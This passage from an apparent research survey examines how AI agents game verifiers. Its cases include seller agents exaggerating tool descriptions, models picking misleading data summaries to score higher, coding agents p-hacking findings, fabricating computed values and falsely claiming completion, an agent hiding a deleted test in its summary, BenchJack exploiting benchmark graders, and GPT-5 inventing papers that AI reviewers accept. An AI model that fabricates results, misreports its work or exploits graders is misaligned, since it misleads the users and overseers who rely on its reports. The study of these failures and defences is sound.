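If passing costs a reliable agent c_H, the condition becomes c + c_H > g, and c_H must also not exceed g, or reliable agents won't take the checks. Callers can raise c by setting tasks whose answers they already know. They can also remember how an agent performed, but this works only if a discredited agent can't return under a new name. On EvoMap, a new identity starts with 200 credits and a reputation of 50, so an agent may lose little by abandoning a bad record.

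Mittal's evidence is a proof and a simulation built on the same assumptions. In the simulation, reliability falls to 55 per cent within a few rounds when agents' claims are free, and stays near 92 per cent when c is 1.5 times g. These figures illustrate the theory and do not describe any existing network.

### Sellers that write their own descriptions

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory with real models. The experiment had two markets of ten data-collection tools each, one for Amazon and one for Instagram. An agent wrote each tool's description and could revise it every round. Its instructions set the objective of being selected more often and included nothing about honesty or exaggeration. Two buyer agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose tools based only on the descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which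 choices would have succeeded.

With all five models that played the sellers, the sellers came to claim more types of data in their tool descriptions, including some the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers succeeded about as often as before. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. The buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 89 to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77 to 40 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for random choice.

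Buyers under the fifth model ended up near chance, as the lemons argument predicts when descriptions stop carrying information, whereas buyers in Prakash's main simulation ended up below chance. Sellers under the other four models had the same incentive and could have made the same false claims at no cost, but their descriptions stayed accurate enough to be useful. Mittal's proof assumes that every seller will make any claim that benefits it, which the sellers under these four models did not do in the experiment.

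The tools never changed, so the experiment could not show whether sellers would stop investing in quality. Buyers also did not see the usage counts and vendor names that they might use in a real market to judge a seller's reputation. Still, the most capable tool's share of choices fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and market, including some in which buyers were no worse off. A vendor in that position would have less reason to pay for a better tool, even before buyers noticed any decline.

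## Gaming by choosing which evidence to show

Besides supplying false evidence, such as an inflated confidence figure or an exaggerated tool description, an agent can raise its score by choosing which true evidence to show. The hotel agent did this when it listed the steps it had completed and omitted the error message. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined this kind of selection. In one, an agent chose which summary of a dataset the verifier would read, and in the other, an agent chose which reasons to give for its own work.

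### Finding an equation in data

Suppose someone releases dye into a stream. The concentration of dye at any point, u, changes because the current carries the dye along (advection) and because the dye spreads out (diffusion). The equation for this is

u_t = −c u_x + D u_xx

Here u_t is the rate at which the concentration changes over time, u_x is its slope along the stream, and u_xx is its curvature. The speed of the current is c, and D sets how quickly the dye spreads. Equation discovery infers the terms on the right-hand side from recorded values of u.

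In *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, Oikonomou and Raonic (2026) gave an agent control over one step of this process. Their verifier has a library of eight candidate terms and tests all 92 combinations of one to three terms. It fits each combination to part of the data and measures the misfit on the rest, where 0 means a perfect fit and a value near 1 means the equation explains almost nothing. If the best combination has a misfit of 0.05 or less and passes a few other checks, the verifier identifies it as the equation. If even the best combination has a misfit of 0.20 or more, the verifier rejects the whole library, which amounts to finding that some necessary physics is missing. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

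Slopes and curvatures calculated from noisy measurements are unreliable, so the verifier avoids them. Instead, it multiplies the data by smooth waves, called test functions, and adds up the products over space and time. The agent chooses how many time samples to use (7, 13 or 25) and how many test functions (two, three, four or five), so there are twelve permitted summaries. A fixed program computes all twelve from the same recording, so the agent cannot falsify any of them. In the notation used earlier, o contains the recording and e is only the agent's choice of summary.

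Some of the summaries are misleading. The fifth test function goes through five half-waves during the recording, so seven samples provide barely more than one reading per half-wave. This makes the sum over time badly wrong, and the error shows up as misfit. From that summary alone, the verifier cannot distinguish misfit caused by coarse sampling from misfit caused by a missing term. Oikonomou and Raonic use the term "evidence-view gaming" for exploiting a score by choosing among permitted summaries.

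### Why the wrong verdict scored higher

Each summary has a public score, which the agent can see before it chooses. A definite verdict earns 10 points plus a bonus for how clear-cut it looks:

identified: 10 + the smallest of (1 − misfit/0.05), (gap/0.006 − 1) and (1 − κ/12)

rejected: 10 + (misfit/0.20 − 1)

The gap is the winning combination's lead over its closest rival, and κ measures how much small errors in the data could change the fitted numbers. The bonus is at most 4, and the deduction for the number of samples is less than 0.001, so it hardly matters.

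In one case, the true equation contained advection and diffusion, and both terms were in the library.

| Summary | Misfit | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 samples, 5 test functions | 0.953 | 10 + (0.953/0.20 − 1) ≈ 13.77 | Library rejected (wrong) |
| 25 samples, 2 test functions | 0.006 | 10 + (1 − 1.528/12) ≈ 10.87 | Advection and diffusion (right) |

Nine of the twelve summaries led to the right equation, and two were inconclusive. Only the summary with seven samples and five test functions led to a wrong verdict, and it had the highest score.

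The formula favours rejection in general. An identification cannot score above 11, while a rejection's score rises with the misfit and passes 11 once the misfit exceeds 0.40. With seven samples, the size of the misfit barely distinguished false rejections from genuine ones (the AUROC was 0.589, where 0.5 is guessing), although a larger misfit is normally stronger evidence that a term is missing, which gives some reason to score it higher.

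The main test had 1,800 cases covering six types of equation at several noise levels. In 1,500 cases, the library contained the true equation. In the other 300, the researchers had deliberately left a necessary term out of the library, so that rejecting it would sometimes be right. A program that always took the summary with the highest score rejected the library every time, so it was wrong in all 1,500 cases where the library contained the true equation. The summary with 25 samples and two test functions never caused a false rejection in those cases.

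The total failure depends on the scoring formula, which the researchers wrote for the experiment. They later tried 289 settings of two of its constants on a separate set of cases. The best settings cut the errors from 180 out of 180 to 13, although the researchers knew the right answers when they chose those settings.

### An incomplete equation that fitted better

A test on outside data produced the opposite mistake. The researchers used a simulation of two quantities that react with each other and spread, taken from PDEBench, a public collection of physics simulations. They adapted the verifier and the score to this simulation before looking at the 900 test cases. The program that maximised the score was wrong in 72 cases, and in 69 of those it accepted an equation that lacked diffusion.

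All 69 errors came from the summary with 25 samples and two test functions, the same settings that gave the right answer in the advection and diffusion example. Banning the coarsest time grid would therefore not prevent the problem. The incomplete equation had a median misfit of 0.0033, compared with 0.0086 for the correct equation under the summary with 25 samples and five test functions. The score here rewarded a close fit, as most scientists would, so this result does not depend on an unusual preference for rejection.

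The 69 errors came from 23 of the 60 recordings, each repeated at three noise levels, so they are not 69 independent failures. The saved results also do not show why the verifier dropped diffusion, because the software stored only the winning combination. The full equation might have passed the checks under the same summary.

### How instructions changed the models' choices

The program that produced these errors follows the score mechanically. To see what language models would do, Oikonomou and Raonic showed three Claude models the table of twelve summaries, with each summary's misfit, verdict and score, and required them to choose one. They varied only the stated goal. Each figure below is the number of wrong verdicts out of 180 cases where the library was complete.

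| Goal | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Be decisive | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Maximise the score | 174 | 144 | 102 |
| Report missing physics | 179 | 180 | 180 |

The models were nearly always right when told to be accurate, even though the table they saw contained the same scores. The wording of the last instruction helps explain the failures under it, because a model told to report missing physics had to pick a row, and only rows with a rejection reported any. The instruction to maximise the score did not mention missing physics, yet it produced 102 to 174 wrong verdicts.

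In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model which summary it trusted least. Opus named the one with seven samples and five test functions in 188 of 216 cases. In those 188 cases, it chose that summary twice when told to be accurate and 175 times when told to report missing physics. Sonnet and Haiku showed the same pattern. All three models could often pick out the bad summary when asked, but because the question came in a separate conversation, their answers do not prove that they had the problem in mind when they chose.

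A model that follows the score less closely can make fewer mistakes. In an earlier set of 24 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the highest-scoring summary every time (the researchers ignored a formatting fault in four replies) and was wrong in 20. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model, seldom chose that summary and was wrong in two.

### Requiring four summaries to agree

One defence is to accept a verdict only if several summaries support it. Oikonomou and Raonic group summaries by sample count, and the four summaries in each group differ in their number of test functions. A group counts only if all four verdicts are definite and identical, down to the terms in the equation. If several groups qualify, the rule selects the one with the highest minimum score. If none qualifies, the result is inconclusive.

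In the advection and diffusion example, the four summaries with seven samples led to one correct identification, two inconclusive verdicts and one rejection, so that group failed. All four summaries led to the right equation at 13 samples and again at 25. The lowest score was 10.30 in the 13-sample group and 10.52 in the 25-sample group, so the verdict under the rule came from the 25-sample group.

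A simpler defence is to give the agent no choice and always use the summary with 25 samples and five test functions, which the researchers call the fixed fine view.

| Test set | Rule | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 1,800 cases | Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 | 100% |
| | Four-view agreement | 1,435 | 3 | 362 | 79.89% |
| | Fixed fine view | 1,442 | 41 | 317 | 82.39% |
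| PDEBench, 900 cases | Highest score | 828 | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| | Four-view agreement | 645 | 0 | 255 | 71.67% |
| | Fixed fine view | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Requiring agreement worked better on the main test, giving 38 fewer wrong answers than the fixed view and only seven fewer right ones. On PDEBench, it withheld 255 answers that the fixed view got right and prevented no errors, because the fixed view had made none. Both defences remove most of the benefit of choosing summaries to get a favourable verdict, because the designer decides in advance which summaries count.

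Agreement among the four summaries is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate experiments would be, because all four summaries come from one recording and the set of two test functions is contained in the set of five. In the three cases where agreement gave a wrong answer on the main test, a reference calculation with 49 samples was wrong too. When the researchers tried a related rule on test functions that did not overlap, it also made no errors, but its right answers fell from 605 to 489 out of 720.

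If the verifier is poor, its summaries can agree on a wrong answer. In a harder test with two-dimensional equations, even the high-resolution reference was right in only 57 per cent of noiseless cases. The agreement rule gave 6,761 definite answers for equations in the library, all of them wrong. The rule was also wrong in 155 of 240 cases when noise was raised to 5 per cent, from 0.5 per cent or less in the main test.

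All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the agents chose from a prepared list. The study did not test agents that could construct their own summaries. Such an agent might find four that agree on the wrong answer.

### Choosing among valid analyses

Agents that analyse data for researchers have far more than twelve options, because they can decide which outcome to study, which people to include and which other factors to adjust for. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested what current agents do with this freedom in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and outcomes such as earnings, debt and health. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked the agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study.

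By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, meaning that data with no real effect would produce a result at least that strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54 per cent. The individual analyses were sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new datasets without effects, the programs gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9 per cent of the time. The reported p-values were misleading, although a careful reader may have had some warning because the prompt encouraged agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

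*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that, in studies that use language models to produce data, rerunning the reported configuration may give similar results even if someone chose it because it gave the desired conclusion. Checking that the code runs and gives the reported number would therefore not reveal how the configuration was chosen.

Gunsilius and colleagues instead estimate how strongly the agent's choice depended on the result. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then divide the samples into those where the analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally and those where it looks worse, and let a fresh agent analyse samples from both groups. Let p be the original p-value, a₁ the share of agents that choose the same analysis when it looks favourable, and a₀ the share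 that choose it when it does not. The corrected value is

p_corrected = p a₁ ÷ [p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀]

If fresh agents choose the reported analysis equally often on favourable samples and on others, the p-value stays the same. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna reported p = 0.0123. Fresh agents chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others. This raised the p-value to about 0.03, so the result remained significant. In the simulated trials, fresh agents chose the reported analysis on an average of 10.1 per cent of favourable samples and 0.31 per cent of others. At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 would become about 0.25.

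The correction reduced the share of false findings in the simulated trials from 98 to 5.1 per cent, but it required 640 extra agent runs per analysis. It also missed more real effects. When the programme did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5 per cent of datasets, compared with 78.8 per cent for a test of employment chosen in advance.

An agent can also select among its estimates at the last step, when it draws a conclusion from them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, in 20 runs each. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two runs. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18. The share of its estimates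 that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19 to 26 per cent. The other agent, Codex, found support for the hypothesis in three runs under neutral instructions and in five when told to select.

Claude Code mostly achieved this by leaving out the rule for what would count as support. Ten of its conclusions quoted a rule it had written down beforehand when the instructions were neutral, compared with two when it was told to select evidence. The agent was following instructions, so the experiment shows how easily a user can obtain a favourable verdict but provides little evidence about what an agent would do unprompted.

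Such findings can quickly become outdated. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which agents played someone for or against immigration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced results that matched its assigned views, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna did not. The way Sonnet 4.6 and its two contemporaries chose among the twelve summaries may therefore not predict well how newer Claude models would choose. However, GPT-6-Luna still selected strongly when asked for a compelling finding, so its resistance to the pressure of an assigned view did not extend to that request.

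### Scoring an agent's reasons

In the other main study, *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026), an agent designs machine-learning pipelines. For a task such as predicting whether a bank customer is a good credit risk, it chooses which features of the data to use, a type of model and the model's settings. It also explains its choices, for example by claiming that a certain feature is important. The researchers check such a claim by removing the feature, retraining the model and seeing whether its accuracy falls. To check a claim about the type of model or a setting, they change that instead.

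Their Rationale Consistency Score (RCS) is the average fall in accuracy over all the agent's claims:

RCS(P) = (1/k) × Σ max(0, Q(P) − Q(P¬C))

Here P is the pipeline, k is the number of claims, Q is accuracy, and P¬C is the pipeline altered to contradict claim C. The sum runs over all the claims.

Suppose the agent makes eight claims. Contradicting one of them lowers accuracy by 0.04, and contradicting any of the others makes no difference. The score is 0.04 ÷ 8 = 0.005. If the agent deletes the other seven, the score rises to 0.04, eight times as high, although the pipeline is the same. Each deletion raises the score, from a factor of 8/7 for the first to a factor of 2 for the last. Lee and colleagues call this strategy claim minimisation.

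If removing an "important" feature changes nothing, the claim that it matters was probably wrong, and deleting that claim improves the explanation. But the formula also rewards deleting claims that are right. If contradicting one claim lowers accuracy by 0.04 and contradicting another lowers it by 0.02, the average is 0.03, and dropping the weaker claim raises it to 0.04. Deleting any claim below the average raises the score, so an agent that cares only about the score should end up with a single claim.

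Adding the falls in accuracy instead of averaging them would remove this incentive, but it would encourage the agent to make extra claims. The formula counts a failed claim as zero, so the agent could list every feature it used without lowering its score. Averaging can also reward padding when the agent has many claims that are easy to support. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography scored by the share of its statements that are supported. The biography can get a perfect score by repeating ten times that its subject is human.

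A separate reward for usefulness can help. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding a model only for the share of its claims that were supported raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but its answers won 43.5 per cent of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent, and the share of supported claims still rose by almost as much.

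### Whether the agent found the shortcut

An agent has little reason to game a score that hardly affects the outcome. Lee and colleagues therefore first measured how much weight their verifier carried. The search for a good pipeline maximises Q + λ × RCS, where λ is the weight on the verifier's score. They define the pressure ratio as

ρ = (average of λ × RCS over the run) ÷ (standard deviation of Q over the run)

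If the verifier adds 0.001 on average and the accuracy of the proposed pipelines typically varies by 0.02, ρ is 0.05. In the system's original configuration, average ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.089 across six datasets. These values were low partly because a rule reduced the weight λ for less accurate pipelines. On the credit dataset, the rule cut the average weight to about a third of what the settings implied. With ρ this low, a developer who saw no gaming would have learned almost nothing about whether the verifier could withstand it.

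The ratio ρ can also overstate the verifier's influence, because its numerator is an average. A verifier that gave every pipeline the same large bonus would have a high ρ without affecting any choice. The researchers therefore counted how often the verifier's score changed which pipeline ranked first. In the original configuration, this happened in 5 of 18 runs, always between pipelines with equal accuracy. At the two highest weights they tested, it happened in 78 and 72 per cent of runs, and the new top pipeline was sometimes about 0.2 less accurate.

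The high weights raised ρ to as much as 63.7, but the agent did not shorten its explanations. The number of claims showed no significant downward trend on any dataset. There was still no such trend when the researchers changed the search method and roughly doubled the number of attempts.

Lee and colleagues call this result largely structural, because the set-up made the shortcut hard to find. The agent received its accuracy and its RCS after each attempt but not a count of its claims, and it had at most 38 attempts. The search procedure tracked which types of pipeline did well, but not which lengths of explanation did. The working version of RCS also weakens the incentive to delete claims. When the agent names three or more important features, the verifier removes some of them together and records a single fall in accuracy, so deleting a claim may not change the score.

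When a prompt explained the averaging and asked for fewer claims, the agent made 18 to 35 per cent fewer on four of the six datasets and almost the same number on the other two. Because the prompt included both the explanation and the request, the experiment cannot show whether an agent that only knew the formula would have acted on it. An agent trained over thousands of attempts, or one that could see its claim count, would have a better chance of discovering the shortcut.

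### Querying the verifier before committing

The agent may not need to discover anything if it can consult the verifier first. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues let the agent test features before it submitted a pipeline and its reasons. In each attempt, it could remove up to four features, one at a time, to see how each affected accuracy. The agent used nearly all of these tests. The researchers looked for a selection pattern, in which the agent makes fewer claims and a larger share of them pass. They also measured RCS on held-out data not used in the search.

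| Dataset | Claims per attempt | Share of tested claims that passed | RCS on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 12.4 → 11.7 | 40% → 50% | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 10.5 → 10.3 | 38% → 41% | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Madelon (synthetic) | 25.6 → 14.8 | 50% → 51% | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Butterfly images | 15.5 → 14.3 | 49% → 50% | 0.093 → 0.090 |
| Product descriptions | 17.6 → 12.6 | 54% → 49% | 0.069 → 0.024 |
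| Electricity prices | 8.9 → 11.1 | 46% → 49% | 0.040 → 0.041 |

The pattern appeared on the first four datasets. On the credit data, a developer who watched only the pass rate would have seen it improve from 40 to 50 per cent while the score on new data fell by half.

Testing claims before making them and dropping those that fail is good practice, because it makes an agent's explanation more accurate. But some features pass by luck on a particular dataset, and claims about them will pass again if the verifier uses the same data. GPT-6-Luna's significant results similarly disappeared on new datasets, so a check on data the agent has not queried is more informative.

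The evidence for the pattern is thin. The researchers ran each condition only three times per dataset. When they ran one configuration twice, the number of claims differed by up to 11.4 per cent and the pass rate by up to six percentage points. On the four datasets with the pattern, only the fall in claims on Madelon and the rise in the pass rate on the credit data exceeded these differences, so none of the four clearly showed both fewer claims and a higher pass rate.

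A cap in the working formula could also explain the fall in held-out RCS on the credit data. The formula limits each fall in accuracy to 0.02 for pipelines with ten features or fewer. All the winning pipelines from agents with access to the tests were that small, and no other winning pipelines were. The cap didn't affect the results on the product descriptions, where the pipelines were much larger, but those results varied so widely between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

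The study used one language model, Upstage's Solar Pro 3, and a verifier the researchers built themselves. It covered only design tasks in which a program can automatically contradict a claim. Many explanations can't be tested this way because there is no feature to remove and no model to retrain.

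## Reported results with no work behind them

An agent sometimes presents a number it never calculated, reports a test it never ran or claims an approval that nobody gave. This differs from showing the most favourable of several real analyses, because no work supports the report. The agent may know that the report is false, or it may have assumed without checking that the work had succeeded. A verifier that gives such a report a good score has not checked that the work took place.

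### Tracing an answer to its source

Most benchmarks check whether an answer is right, but not how the agent reached it. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined finished runs for results reported without the work behind them. They used 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 11 fields, in which scripts compare an agent's output with experts' answers. Five agents attempted each task once. The researchers could not re-run the grading script offline for 11 tasks, so the rates below are out of 97.

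Their method finds the values in each output that match the experts' answers, which the agents never saw. It then searches the run's record for each value's source. Suppose the right price for a financial option is 12.84. If a program that the agent ran printed 12.84, the value counts as derived. If 12.84 was in the prompt or in a file the agent read, it counts as given. If the number first appears when the agent types it into its answer file, the record contains no work that could have produced it.

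Some tasks allow a direct answer, so a value with no source is not enough to count a run as "gamed". A judge, GPT-5.5, reads the prompt, the agent's messages and its code, and considers whether the task required the agent to compute the value. The judge votes three times, and the run counts as gamed only if most of the votes are for "gamed". A run can also count as gamed because the agent copied a value from the prompt that it should have computed, or because it admitted to making a value up.

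| Agent | Gamed runs, of 97 | Of these, fabricated | Gamed runs among passes | False claims of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 (10.3%) | 10 | 1 of 22 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (14.4%) | 11 | 3 of 15 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 (25.8%) | 23 | 3 of 16 | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 (39.2%) | 34 | 6 of 19 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 (50.5%) | 44 | 10 of 21 | 40 |

Fabrication accounts for 78 to 100 per cent of the gamed runs, depending on the agent. Gemini's gaming rate is the least certain, because 28 of its runs left nothing to trace. If all 28 were also gamed, the rate would be 54.6 per cent.

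Unusually, "fabricated" values in the table are all correct, because the method does not trace made-up values that differ from the experts' answer. An agent can arrive at a correct value without visible work by guessing among a few options, remembering a published result, or doing the calculation in its reasoning instead of running a program. It then gives the false impression that it followed the procedure the task required.

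In 63 of the 136 gamed runs, the benchmark recorded a failure, so the agent gained little or nothing from the unsupported values. Sediqin and colleagues say that a gamed verdict means there is no traceable computation, whether or not the agent intended to cheat.

### How reliable the tracing is

The researchers checked all 63 gamed verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol against the full record and upheld every one. They also planted correct values in runs that the method had cleared. The method flagged 36 of 38 when the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when a program had written it.

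That second result shows a large gap in the method. If an agent puts an invented number into a program, the program's output looks like a source for that number. The agent decides what its program prints, so the output isn't independent evidence, even though command output seems to belong to o, the independent record. The method can also miss invented entries in a large table, because it clears the whole table if a program produced the file. Both gaps would make the true rates higher than the published ones. Calculations done in reasoning that the record omits would make the true rates lower, and checking the record by hand cannot rule them out.

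The rate also depends on the kind of task. On Terminal-Bench, where tests check the final state of a computer, between 4.5 and 12.1 per cent of runs were gamed, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol had no gamed runs among its 19 passes there, compared with 10 of 21 on Agents' Last Exam. Many Terminal-Bench tasks ask for working code, so agents have few answer values to make up. The method also does not check for code that an agent wrote only to satisfy the tests.

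Only 19 of the study's 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, or 22.6 per cent, survived all its checks. This does not mean that agents invented the results in the other 65. The researchers rejected 50 passes by re-running the benchmark's own grader on the saved output and repeating each task five times. They rejected another 15 by tracing values and testing the agents' claims. One of the 19 survivors was a Gemini run that had earned full marks, although all five repeats scored zero. It passed the stability check because the rule required only that the repeats agree with one another.

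### False claims of completion

An agent's closing message can be false even when every value in its output has a source. Sediqin and colleagues re-ran the grader and compared claims of success with the new result rather than the original score, so that a grading error would not make an honest agent look dishonest. By this test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a false claim in 55 of 97 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 17.

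The agents could not see the experts' answers, so an agent that finished its work, noticed no error and reported success may have believed its report. The study calls a false claim hard if the output had a concrete defect, such as a missing file or a wrong value, and soft if the study found none. In a typical soft claim, the agent said all checks had passed when its own numbers were below the required level. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 40 false claims, 38 were hard, whereas 29 of Sonnet 4.6's 55 were soft.

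Hard claims are more serious for a user who relies on the output, but soft ones can be better evidence of what the agent knew. An agent may not notice that a value is wrong, but if its own output shows that it missed a target, it had the contrary evidence. It may still have failed to compare its result with the target.

### Test results that the agent could have written

Some unearned passes come from errors in the verifier. When Sediqin and colleagues re-ran the grader of Agents' Last Exam, between two and nine of each agent's recorded passes became failures.

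Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for flaws in benchmarks before agents could exploit them. One of the eight types of flaw they describe is a verifier that relies on output the agent could have influenced. For example, a coding benchmark may run its official tests on the agent's code and then read the results from a file. If the agent's code can change the test environment, the agent can also affect the file's contents. The file may then list every test as passed when the code would have failed them.

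SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs, has this flaw. Its results file is therefore part of e, even though it looks like test output. EvoMap's empty validation tests similarly looked like safeguards.

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an auditing agent that searches a benchmark for flaws and tries to get a high score without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Because it used different flaws on different benchmarks, those scores do not measure the damage from misplaced trust in test output alone.

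BenchJack was instructed to find exploits, so its success shows that an agent could game these benchmarks, not that agents usually do. A benchmark with the flaw can still produce valid scores if no agent exploits it. Many of the flaws could also be fixed. On four benchmarks without fatal design problems, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent.

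### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

A reviewer of a scientific paper often has less independent evidence than a coding benchmark does, because the author wrote everything in the paper. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers on AI research without running any experiments. It made up numerical results, turned them into figures and tables, and wrote a complete paper with citations. An automatic check confirmed only that the document compiled and had the expected parts. To make each paper persuasive, GPT-5 used either one of five strategies or all five at once.

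Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers, and their average overall score decided whether a paper was accepted. To choose a pass mark, the researchers ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. A mark of 7 came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7 per cent. The researchers also used a more lenient mark of 6.67. Real submissions that scored 6.67 or higher had an estimated chance of acceptance of at least 50 per cent.

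| Strategy | Accepted, mark of 7 | Accepted, mark of 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern | Accepting score from o3 despite its own concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Choose favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Add elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% | 52.0% |
| Polish the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
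| Include a proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% | 40.9% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% | 29.5% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 82.0%" comes from the best strategy and the lenient mark. Under the stricter mark, even the least successful strategy got 32 per cent of its invented papers accepted, about the same as the conference's rate for real submissions. GPT-5 did this without feedback from the reviewers. However, the experiment had no comparison group of papers by GPT-5 describing real experiments, so part of the success may be due to the reviewers favouring GPT-5's prose.

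The last column of the table shows how often a reviewer raised a concern about integrity and still gave an accepting score, which Jiang and colleagues call concern-acceptance conflict. o3 gave accepting scores to between 26 and 52 per cent of the papers it flagged, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini, the rate reached 100 per cent under three strategies, but each of those figures is based on only about two to five flagged papers.

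These rates show that a warning often failed to prevent acceptance. A conference that sorted papers by score alone would miss these warnings. The reviewers did not necessarily ignore their own concerns, which may have lowered a score without bringing it below the pass mark. Testing this would require comparing the scores with those of papers that drew no concerns.

When asked to look for fabrication, the reviewers gave more warnings but did not accept fewer papers. On a set of 50 real and 50 invented papers, the share that received a warning from at least one reviewer rose from 57 to 86 per cent, while the share accepted at the stricter acceptance threshold rose from 28 to 44 per cent. Those figures combine the two groups, so some of the additional acceptances may have gone to real papers. o3 flagged 82 per cent of the invented papers and 45 per cent of the real ones. When detection was its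 only task, it flagged 98 per cent of the invented papers and 84 per cent of the real ones. The accuracy of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 stayed within six percentage points of chance.

Newer reviewers may do better than these three models, which all date from 2025. Some 2026 judges resisted misleading text about videos and pictures, but they could check the text against the video or picture itself. A reviewer of an invented paper has only the paper, and a careful forgery can contain exactly the same table as an honest report. A better reviewer could still catch implausible numbers and contradictions, but it would need code, data or logs to establish that the experiment took place.

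### Overselling in ordinary coding sessions

GPT-5 invented those results because the researchers told it to. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) measured how often coding agents overstate their success when people use them for real work. The study covers about 8,600 sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the study.

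Zhang defines overselling as making overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring an unfinished task done, overstating certainty or concealing remaining errors. Claude Fable drafted a rubric from a description and annotated examples, and the researchers reviewed it and rewrote parts by hand. A language-model judge then used the rubric to record whether overselling occurred in each session, whether the decision was a close call and whether the case was severe. To be severe, a case had to be flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing malicious intent) or have serious consequences, such as damage that is difficult to reverse.

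The judge found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, or about 86, and in 0.1 per cent of 3,627 Transluce sessions, or about four. The study's summary figure of around 2 per cent therefore applies only to SWE-chat, the public collection, and the rate for both sets together is about 1 per cent. These figures exclude milder overstatement. The researchers designed the rubric to avoid false alarms about severe cases, so it may have missed some real ones. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

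In one session, the agent had to update a project's integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. In its closing summary, it then marked the test conversion as complete and listed 16 converted tests in the same file. That number may well be right, so checking it would not reveal the missing test. Zhang also reports agents that falsely claimed approval from other agents assigned to review their work.

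### What the agent knew

The deleted-test case is fairly strong evidence that the agent knowingly misstated the facts, because it had written down the inconvenient one just before its summary. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's unchecked assurances to customers look more like carelessness.

An agent can also fabricate a result openly. In one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gamed runs, the agent admitted that it could not run the required simulation engine and had built results by hand to resemble the engine's output. If the user saw that admission, the agent did not conceal the fabrication, but a grader that read only the output file would still have been misled.

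Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often named the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

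The models' written reasoning was not much more helpful, because it often did not mention the cheating. A model that left it out may have been hiding something or may never have considered the rules. In some runs, however, a model asked itself whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Those runs are much better evidence of a deliberate choice than a false statement alone.

The remedy depends partly on why the agent reported an unsupported result. A careless agent needs to check the outcome before it reports success, but checking may not stop a deceitful agent from misreporting it. In either case, a verifier that trusts a file the agent could have written needs to be fixed.

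### Newer and older models

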